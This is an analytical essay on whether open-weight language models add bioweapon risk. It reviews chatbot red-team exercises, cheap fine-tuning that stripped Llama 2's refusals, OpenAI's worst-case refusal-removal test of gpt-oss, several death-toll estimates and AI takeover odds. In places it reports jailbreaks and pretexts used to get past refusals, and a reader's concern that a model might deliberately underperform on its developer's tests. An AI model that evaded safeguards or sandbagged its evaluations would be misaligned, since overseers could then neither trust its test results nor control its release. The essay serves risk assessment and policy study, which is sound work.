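The class exercise became the most widely cited experiment on the subject. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that students without a scientific background, along with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one computer with access to GPT-4, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots, some of them open source.

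The chatbots named four viruses, including the 1918 flu and the H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets. They explained in outline how scientists build viruses from synthetic DNA, found laboratory protocols, and suggested ways around the checks that some DNA suppliers make. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals. The third claimed to be worried about laboratory leaks and met no refusals.

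Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. They described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They blamed this mainly on the lack of a suitable virus. Smallpox would spread but is too hard for an amateur to make, many people have some immunity to the 1918 flu, and the other two viruses in the exercise probably do not spread well enough between humans.

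They still estimated that releasing the 1918 virus would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic and a tenth of its 1918 fatality rate among the infected. They did not show their working, but the figure is easy to reproduce. The 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people out of about 1.8 billion, which would be about 220 million deaths in today's population. A tenth of that is 22 million, and 5% of 22 million is 1.1 million. The estimate assumes that somebody has made and released the virus. The exercise could not measure how likely that was, or how much a chatbot would change the odds.

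Soice and colleagues asked for outside experts to test large models before the public could use them, for suppliers to screen all synthetic DNA, and for developers to remove dangerous papers from their training data. They thought removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They did not call for a ban on open models.

Four months later, several of the same people studied open weights directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The study had 17 participants, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, who openly pretended to be terrorists and asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 virus. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Other developers had tuned the "Spicy" version to stop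 it refusing. The tuning cost about $200, while training the original model had cost millions.

The participants made their bad intentions obvious so that even Llama 2's weak safeguards would catch their requests. This imitated a future model with perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request, however cleverly worded. The researchers could then test whether the safeguards still worked once somebody else could modify the weights.

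The Base model almost always refused, and the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. The researchers found that the Spicy model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. But someone who can do this already knows much of what the model is supposed to teach.

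Neither exercise had a control group that used only the internet. Participants could also search the web alongside the chatbots, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Gopal and colleagues showed that safety training is easy to remove, since their two models differed only in their tuning and behaved very differently. But they could not show that either model would make a terrorist more dangerous than a search engine would.

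They proposed that developers who publish weights, or fail to keep them from being stolen, should pay for any catastrophe that follows, whoever causes it. Lawmakers would decide how severe a catastrophe must be to qualify, perhaps setting the threshold as a fraction of covid's death toll or economic damage. Developers would have to carry insurance, and releasing weights without it would bring severe criminal penalties. The scheme would cover catastrophes of every kind, including those unrelated to biology.

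One critic in the discussion under *Propaganda or Science* objected that such a rule in 1995 would have stopped the release of 99.9% of open-source software. That seems exaggerated, because hardly any program of the time could have caused a fraction of covid's deaths, and Gopal and colleagues wanted insurance to cost nothing where there was no feasible path to catastrophe. Pricing insurance for a capable model is a harder problem, because insurers have no record of AI-assisted pandemics to work from. If they all declined to cover a model, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing it.

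### A policy paper on open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was the policy paper that drew the most criticism. It had more than 20 authors, mostly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and included no original experiment. They accepted that openness had greatly benefited software so far, but argued that some near-future AI models might be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

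Seger and colleagues' main argument was that they expected open release to favour attackers over defenders more often for AI than for other software, though they called this conclusion tentative. When somebody publishes a flaw in ordinary software, attackers could often have found it anyway, and a developer can fix it with an automatic update. Flaws in AI models are harder to fix, and people who like what an unsafe version can do have no reason to update it.

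They listed five kinds of misuse: influence campaigns, state surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They defined extreme risks as risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and cited an earlier definition that gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples. A cyberattack on a power grid could meet that description. Their examples of models that might be too dangerous to release also included ones that could manipulate people very effectively.

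Their recommendations were fairly mild. They said developers should assess the risks before publishing weights, including what a model could do after fine-tuning, and should consider releasing it in stages or only to vetted researchers. Standards bodies and open-source communities should work out which parts of a model are safe to publish. Governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability or licensing.

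The authors wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky or making predictions about the next generation. But elsewhere they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. A legislator would probably act on this precautionary assumption much as they would on a prediction, though the two are not quite the same.

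### 1a3orn's two principles

For *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn followed the policy paper's citations on biology to check the evidence behind them. Several led to the one-hour class exercise. Seger and colleagues cited it twice, and others cited it too, including the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The policy paper also cited *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which contains no experiments and does not establish how much better language models are than search engines at teaching dangerous biology. 1a3orn gave some weight to Anthropic's conclusions, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them.

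1a3orn proposed two minimum requirements for an argument against open models. The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model can provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. If the main obstacle is something else, such as materials or laboratory skill, it makes more sense to control that. For example, governments control refined uranium rather than censoring every physics textbook.

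Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the first requirement. They claimed only that a model makes the information much easier to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. They wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn replied with a thought experiment in which Google's search technology arrives only in 2020. Researchers could then warn, in almost the same words, that search engines help people find dangerous papers without going through printed journals, but few people would conclude that governments should ban search engines.

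This is a good reply to anyone who thinks added convenience is enough to justify a ban. But search engines may well have made some crimes easier and still been worth having. Comparing a model's harm with its benefit requires knowing how much easier it makes the task, and the studies needed a control group to measure that.

A researcher who co-wrote the Llama 2 paper conceded in the discussion under the essay that a comparison with Google would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one, a significant increase in risk from current open models "does not follow from the paper". The researcher stood by the claim about future models, describing a language model as a cheap domain expert that could help a beginner design experiments and interpret the results. The researcher invited anyone who doubted this to bet that such models would have almost no effect on biological research over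 the next three to ten years.

1a3orn did not deny that models could teach biology, but doubted that a tutor in weapons would be much more useful than a tutor in biotechnology generally. A terrorist could get most of the same lessons from a closed model by asking innocent-sounding questions. If so, restricting open weights would remove only a small part of the help available. This is a strong objection to restricting only open models. It is weaker if companies can spot a pattern in a user's innocent-sounding questions, which they can try to do only when the model runs on their own servers.

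### How much knowledge matters

The blocker principle was harder to apply, because experts disagreed about what the main obstacle was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the old American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Matsakis that biologists rely heavily on skills they can learn only in a laboratory. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue instead that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them.

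1a3orn suggested that if knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty, a language model could remove only that 0.1%. But the difficulties don't simply add up, because an attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose that 100 people try to make a weapon in some decade, that 10% of them work out a sound plan, and that 1% of those with a plan carry it out. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1. If a model raises the share with a sound plan to 50%, the expected number rises fivefold to 0.5, even though laboratory work is still by far the hardest stage.

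That calculation assumes that the people the model helps are as skilled in the laboratory as those who needed no help, which is probably false. If the 40 extra planners each have a 0.01% chance of carrying out the plan, they add only 0.004 expected attacks. The danger therefore depends less on how well a model explains biology than on whether it helps people who can do the laboratory work. A trained biologist with a grudge might gain more from it than a novice. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (early 2026) reports that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers.

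The two MIT papers also note that, in 2023, nobody had published a virus that was both likely to cause a pandemic and practical for an amateur to make, an obstacle no chatbot could then remove. This points to other restrictions, perhaps on research that creates such viruses or on specialised AI tools for designing them. The policy paper acknowledges that narrow AI tools might be dangerous but leaves them outside its scope.

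### Five anthrax deaths and the tail of the distribution

1a3orn was willing to weigh a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters against cures for cancer. The letters killed five people, so a hundred such attacks would kill about 500. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. A discovery that prevented one in 10,000 of those deaths would save roughly 1,000 lives a year, and within six months it would have saved as many people as the attacks killed.

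Critics in the discussion replied that the anthrax letters are a poor guide, because a few very rare biological attacks may cause most of the deaths. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 kill five people each, and the other one starts a pandemic that kills 20 million, about the toll that Soice and colleagues gave for covid. The average attack then kills about 20,000 people. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If each of 24 attacks had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, there would be a 98% chance that none did.

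A short history of small attacks therefore neither rules out nor supports a very high average death toll per attack. If only one attack in 10 million started a pandemic, attacks would kill seven people on average, and the historical record would almost certainly look the same. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is also an average, so it could be correct even if most years had no deaths.

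The Llama 2 co-author noticed another flaw in the comparison. Open models could not do much to cure cancer in 2023, so 1a3orn was counting their future benefits while judging their dangers by a past attack. A model that could make major discoveries about cancer would probably be much better at virology too. 1a3orn answered that specialised biology models were more likely than chatbots to make such discoveries, and that the literature itself used anthrax as an example. The second answer is fair, since *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* speculates that a chatbot might have helped al-Qaeda's scientists learn about anthrax.

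Another commenter found covid reassuring, reasoning that if a virus like that was easy to engineer and nobody had done so deliberately, few people can have wanted to. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble a flu virus, and none is known to have used them for terrorism. This is decent evidence about trained scientists, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a much larger and more varied group had the same skills.

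### Who paid for the research

1a3orn also found that much of the literature came from groups that had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker associated with effective altruism. By 1a3orn's count, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

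1a3orn offered two explanations. One was that Open Philanthropy sincerely worried about biological risks and funded research that happened to lack control groups, and policy writers then overstated the results. The other was that it wanted, and got, science just good enough to cite in the footnotes of papers whose aim of banning open models was already settled. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie in between.

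One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk and that controls on access would do little to reduce that risk. It had also supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Someone who had worked for 18 months at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember only one project the funder had requested, a set of case studies on standards.

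These replies are strong evidence against a plan to buy a particular result, but weaker evidence against a subtler bias. A funder can pay for both sides of an argument while its grantees read and cite only one. 1a3orn complained of finding no mention of the Oxford paper on the institute's website or on two forums popular with people who worry about AI.

Secrecy made the research harder to judge. A SecureBio employee said that people in biosecurity also base their views on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as realistic ways for a beginner to make a virus. The Clinton administration had given a similar reason in 1996 for keeping the facts about foreign encryption out of court. 1a3orn accepted that biosecurity has such secrets, but thought anyone who wanted laws based on them had to be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents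 to check the work.

### Controlled trials in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since run the comparison that the 2023 exercises lacked, with mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory, some with only the internet and others with leading AI models as well. Transformer reported that between 5% and 7% of each group finished the three core tasks and that the models gave no significant help. But that is only about four or five people per group, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The models helped more with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*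 (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reported a larger trial, with 527 teams, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and found biology the least concerning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a new model called Beam, compared it with an existing one, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gave novices material help, but the trial had only 20 people, too few to support that conclusion well. Overall, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing results from written tests and laboratory work.

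### Reasons to put biology first

The selection claim is less plausible because there are good reasons to worry about biology in particular. A contagious virus spreads without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others after five days, the twentieth round of infections, 100 days after the first case, contains about a million people. A chemical weapon does not multiply. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people, but the harm could not spread far beyond the trains. Computer worms do copy themselves, but they seldom kill anyone, and developers can often send out a fix within days.

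A new virus can spread much faster than people can develop defences against it. Covid spread around the world in weeks, while vaccines took about a year to develop and longer to distribute. In 2026 Amodei cited a similar imbalance between attack and defence. The materials for an attack may also be cheap. In 2017 scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from about $100,000 worth of made-to-order DNA. An amateur would need more than the DNA, since these scientists were experts with a proper laboratory, but the DNA cost a tiny fraction of the price of a nuclear weapon.

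These are good reasons to think that the worst case is biological, but they don't show that biology is the most likely way for an open model to cause serious harm. Criminals attack computers every day, and researchers can study thousands of their successes and failures. Someone who ranks dangers by expected harm might therefore put cyberattacks first.

### Did advocates choose biology because they needed a catastrophe?

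Nobody can observe motives directly, but honest concern and a search for a catastrophic reason should lead people to behave differently.

| What to look at | If evidence led advocates to biology | If they needed a catastrophic reason |
|---|---|---|
| When they began to worry about biology | Before open models became an issue | After they already wanted restrictions |
| Other sources of the same danger | They try to control those too | They show little interest in them |
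| A remedy that would keep models open | They accept it if it works | They find reasons to reject it |
| Research methods | They run studies that could prove them wrong | They prefer studies that can only raise alarm |
| New evidence | They change position | They keep the conclusion and change the argument |

The timing of earlier work counts somewhat in the MIT researchers' favor. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who led both projects, published a paper in 2022, before Meta released its first LLaMA model, on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. He had also argued for more openness in genetic engineering, and in their paper about Llama 2 he and his co-authors described themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret these findings".

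Many people in AI policy favoured limits on release before biology became their main reason. In 2019, OpenAI temporarily held back its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam. This fits the part of the selection claim that says advocates already wanted limits. It counts against the part that says they needed a catastrophe, because OpenAI thought much smaller harms were reason enough. Seger and colleagues were still citing scams and influence campaigns in 2023.

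Advocates have also tried to control other sources of the danger. Soice and colleagues wanted suppliers to screen DNA orders, which would also hinder terrorists who don't use AI. Anthropic put extra safeguards on its own closed models, and according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder 2026), the company blocked five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. These measures cost the company money and possibly customers. But a company that sells closed models also gains if the law restricts its open competitors, even if its concern about safety is sincere. Seger and colleagues themselves warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

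The papers were less clear about remedies that would keep models open. Soice and colleagues recommended removing dangerous papers from the training data, which would let developers publish weights more safely. Gopal and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread dangerous abilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. Their insurance scheme was more flexible, since the developer of a model with no biological ability would pay a lower premium.

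Gopal and colleagues reported that further training on virology papers did not appreciably improve the Spicy model. 1a3orn noticed that this finding could support open release, reasoning that if such training adds so little, nobody could easily teach the dangerous knowledge to a model that had never had it. The inference is shaky, because Llama 2's original training had probably included similar papers, leaving little to learn from them. Gopal and colleagues also added the finding only in a revised version, after critics had complained about the extra training, and did not describe how they had tested it.

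The field's methods were poor at first but improved. Neither MIT exercise could have shown that chatbots were harmless, but the Llama 2 co-author looked forward to a more rigorous study by the think tank RAND. In 2024 a controlled trial of that design, with 15 teams, found no significant difference between planning an attack with a language model and planning one with only the internet. SecureBio later worked with RAND to analyse the disappointing laboratory trial in detail, which suggests that it wanted more than alarming results to cite.

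Whether advocates changed position is the hardest test to apply. The main advocates did not drop their concern after trials in 2024 and 2026 found no significant help, and AI companies' warnings grew stronger over the same period. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. This could be stubbornness, but it is also what one would expect from people whose claim was always about future models, which trials of old models can't refute.

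Amodei's forecast to Congress was easier to check because it covered a period of two to three years, which ended in July 2026. The laboratory trial did not support it, but the trial used models from mid-2025, about a year before the period ended, and he had predicted a substantial risk, not a certainty. Rodriguez and colleagues' explanation, that wrong advice held the novices back in 2025, is easier to test. If it is right, a similar group should do better with the more accurate models of 2026. If the group does no better, people who accepted the explanation will have to find another or admit that the models help less than they thought.

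## An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year and the release of gpt-oss, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Leading models from other companies were also beating expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic did not publish the weights of Opus 4, but a company that published its weights would probably soon have an equally capable model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated how many people such a release would kill. A few months later OpenAI trained one of its models to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it.

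### Rebuilding the estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt estimated that companies releasing open-weight models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases them and closed models have good safeguards. Like Lipsitch and Inglesby in their work on laboratory accidents, he multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill. He assumed covid killed about 30 million people, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

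An added chance of exactly 0.1% gives 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000 deaths a year, not 100,000. To reach 100,000 with pandemics the size of covid, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, which is hard to describe as "somewhat more than 0.1%".

The estimate is more plausible if the average pandemic is worse than covid. Greenblatt pointed out that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. He did not say how bad the worst cases would be, but if nine in ten AI-assisted pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million deaths. A 0.1% chance of such a pandemic would then mean 97,000 expected deaths. He also worried that an early attack with heavy press coverage would inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many moderately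 competent people want to cause a pandemic.

He then converted the deaths into money at $1 million to $10 million per life, a range that includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At 100,000 deaths, the cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world economy. To break even, open release would have to produce at least that much value beyond what people could get by using the model through the company's servers. Greenblatt doubted that openness alone was worth so much. With 30,000 deaths, the required value falls to between $30 billion and $300 billion a year, and the lower end seems less far-fetched for a technology that so many businesses use.

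### A second estimate, for lone attackers

Greenblatt believed that relevant experts would give similar figures. This can be checked against a more detailed model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus and avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then multiplied by the roughly 20% chance that an attack would spread and by the likely number of deaths.

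Righetti imagined an AI system that, in a controlled trial, let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a flu virus, and that produced attack plans a panel of experts found satisfactory. He assumed that the world has about 20 million such graduates outside the small group with doctorates in laboratory biology. If the share who could make the virus rose from 1% to 11%, their number would rise from 200,000 to 2.2 million. Allowing for other groups and for people who would be caught, he estimated that the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. He expected almost none of them to want to carry out an attack. Even with AI help, he expected only about 0.06 attempts a year per million capable graduates.

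On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the total could reach 50,000.

| | Greenblatt | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Companies publish weights that significantly help amateurs, instead of keeping them closed with good safeguards | AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards |
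| Added yearly chance of an outbreak | Somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points | About 0.9 percentage points |
| Deaths in the outbreak | About 30 million, perhaps more | 2.5 million |
| Added chance × deaths | At least 30,000 | About 22,500 |
| Published figure for added deaths per year | 100,000 | 12,000 |

Righetti expected outbreaks to be several times as likely as Greenblatt did but only about a twelfth as deadly, and these differences nearly cancel. The gap between their published figures comes more from how each treated extreme cases. Righetti ran his model many times with randomly drawn inputs and reported the median result. His 90% range for total deaths with AI was 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

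A median understates expected harm when a few results are enormous. If Righetti's results follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year with AI and 8,000 without it. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, which is half of Greenblatt's figure instead of an eighth.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had Righetti's model in front of them when they answered, so their agreement is weaker support for it than independent estimates would be. They were also very unsure, with a range of 550 to 250,000 deaths.

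Older forecasts of terrorism do not help much. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, but such an attack might kill only a few people. He also notes that experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

The 10% test is more useful than any of these forecasts because researchers can run it. The eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found that they gave novices no significant help. A rise of ten percentage points would have meant about eight more successes in the AI group, a difference that even a trial of that size would probably have detected. If so, those models had not yet created the situation Righetti described.

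### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

Greenblatt thought publishing such weights would do more harm than good if it had no effect on later dangers from AI, but he advised people most worried about those dangers not to campaign against it. He put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, at roughly 30%. He expected takeover and other causes linked to AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Researchers outside the big companies can use open weights to retrain models, remove their refusals and study their internal workings, which might help prevent a takeover. Open models also show the public what AI can do.

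He didn't publish a calculation of these benefits. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is an expected toll of 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release would break even if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000, because the 100,000 lives saved would equal the number lost.

Warren had used the same reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case to stop a magazine article, whereas Greenblatt was prepared to tolerate the release of dangerous software. Both arguments are weakest in their estimates of probability. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also raise the risk of a takeover by helping outsiders build more capable systems. If nobody can tell whether a release raises or lowers the risk by one part in 16,000, the size of the catastrophe is not enough to decide whether to allow it.

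His other reason was tactical. Open models are popular in several influential groups, and he thought fighting their supporters would be politically damaging. He also did not want to set a precedent, because it would mean a big fight over releases that might still be beneficial.

Greenblatt would not campaign for release, though. He described it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company that released a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He would feel differently if an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. He also wanted people to hold companies to their own safety policies. He thought critics should complain if a company breaks a promise not to publish a model above some level of danger, but should not argue that the release did more harm than good.

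Several developments would change his mind. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add less. If governments and companies seemed likely to handle later risks well, the benefits of release would no longer justify the deaths. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. Release would also be harder to defend if models could speed up research into new biological weapons.

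He also wanted remedies that would leave models open. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would reduce his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year to between 33,000 and 50,000. He thought much stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this stage.

### Objections from readers

One commenter reported that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, a company could publish its small models, keep the large ones closed and preserve most of the research benefit. Filtering biology out of small models would also cost developers less, because customers who want a model for biology would usually choose a large one. Greenblatt apparently replied, conceding that the benefit was uncertain but pointing out that people did use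 a mid-sized Llama model. The commenter's objection weakens his conclusion more than any dispute about the 100,000 deaths, since the research benefit was his main reason for accepting them.

Another commenter doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for cheap and destructive terrorist plots and received plenty of ideas, yet few people carry out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a great deal. But he argued that even a small number of half-competent attempts would justify a probability as low as 0.1%, and he did not think anyone could confidently rule those out.

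Other readers thought he had underestimated the danger. One suggested that a wave of biological attacks would make governments less able to think clearly just when they had to deal with powerful AI. Another feared that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, and the developer would then publish it without knowing what it could do.

A sceptic from outside the field compared the debate to the American attempt to control encryption, and suspected the companies that sell closed AI of self-interest. That suspicion fits Greenblatt poorly, since Greenblatt thought the benefits of open release probably outweighed the harms. Another comment cited Grok 3, a closed model from which users had obtained recipes for chemical weapons. Its developer, xAI, hurried to correct the model, which it could not have done for copies on other people's computers.

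### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI, which had temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. By then it had a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which a model has "High" capability if it can "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

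According to Righetti, the framework's threshold for severe harm is $100 billion of damage. An AI system that passed his two tests would just reach that threshold, with 12,000 extra deaths a year. His reviewers' median figures imply 6,000 extra deaths and about half the damage. A pandemic as deadly as covid would far exceed the threshold, but so could smaller disasters.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is a weak test because anyone can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did the retraining itself. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests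 until it refused almost none. They then trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.

The altered model did better than the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but it remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so someone with much less money and expertise could probably have obtained most of the same help.

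OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference, since Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full datasets. They thought an attacker might also gain little by putting the material back. Greenblatt had hoped that filtering would cut the risk by half or more, but he meant removing problematic virology data, which is more drastic than halving some general biology datasets.

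OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below its High capability threshold. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

The team then compared the altered gpt-oss with rival open models. It was generally the most capable, but often by little. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on one test, slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 on another, and clearly ahead on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI had not given the rivals the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without greatly advancing what open models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release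 the model, as did other considerations, such as the available safeguards.

### How a small addition can permit a large danger

Greenblatt was less sure than OpenAI about o3. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with its full abilities drawn out, would already count as significantly helping amateurs. If the same chance applied to gpt-oss, which did about as well as o3 after malicious training, open models at that level would cause 35,000 expected deaths a year (0.35 × 100,000). If rival open models already accounted for 95% of these, publishing gpt-oss would add 1,750 expected deaths a year.

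A company could therefore accept that open models might cause a pandemic and still decide that its own model would add little to the risk. But an additional 1,750 expected deaths a year would be a lot for any ordinary product, and it looks small only in comparison with the danger other companies have already created.

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk than in its previous releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public. But one could argue that a company that cannot undo a release has more reason to ask how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, including whether its tests missed something. Wallace and colleagues admitted that their biology training data was limited and that a better-equipped attacker might get more capability out of the model.

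They also warned that a series of small releases could raise open models to High capability without any obvious jump. Suppose experts agreed that a model scoring 80 on some test could significantly help novices, and that the best open model scored 60. One company releases a model that scores 63, reasoning that three points are within the test's margin of error. The next company compares its model with that one and releases it at 66. If each release adds three points, the seventh scores 81, and a rule based only on the latest increase would have permitted all seven.

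Companies could avoid this by measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with the internet alone. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) points out that developers would have to share the same baseline, which is often hard to establish. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

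Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In July 2025, a month before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI released a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, and treated it as High in biology. With that lag, open models of similar ability would arrive between January and July 2026.

### Meta's change of course on Muse Spark

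In April 2026 Meta faced a similar choice about Muse Spark, the first in a new family of models. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but offered Muse Spark only through its own assistant, Meta AI. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and loss of control. Chemical and biological weapons were therefore the most likely safety reason for withholding the weights, although Wang did not single out one danger in the quoted remark.

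Meta labeled the model high risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to at least one of its threat scenarios. Meta did not need to expect a pandemic to apply the label, since one of the outcomes it tests for is that people with low or moderate skill obtain weapons of low or medium impact.

After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its assistant. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also looked for persistent misuse and monitored users' behaviour over long periods, which it could do only while the model ran on its own servers. Its testers assumed users would have no access to the weights, so, unlike OpenAI, they did not try malicious fine-tuning. The finding of acceptable risk therefore did not automatically apply to an open release.

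Meta might have reached a different decision if it had used OpenAI's method. Meta's scorecard compares Muse Spark with three unnamed models labelled as open source on tasks that an attacker would find difficult. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, and one of those models scored 56.3. The same model matched Muse Spark on planning and carrying out an attack but scored lower on chemical threats. Meta could have argued that, at least for biology, publishing Muse Spark would add little to what people could already download.

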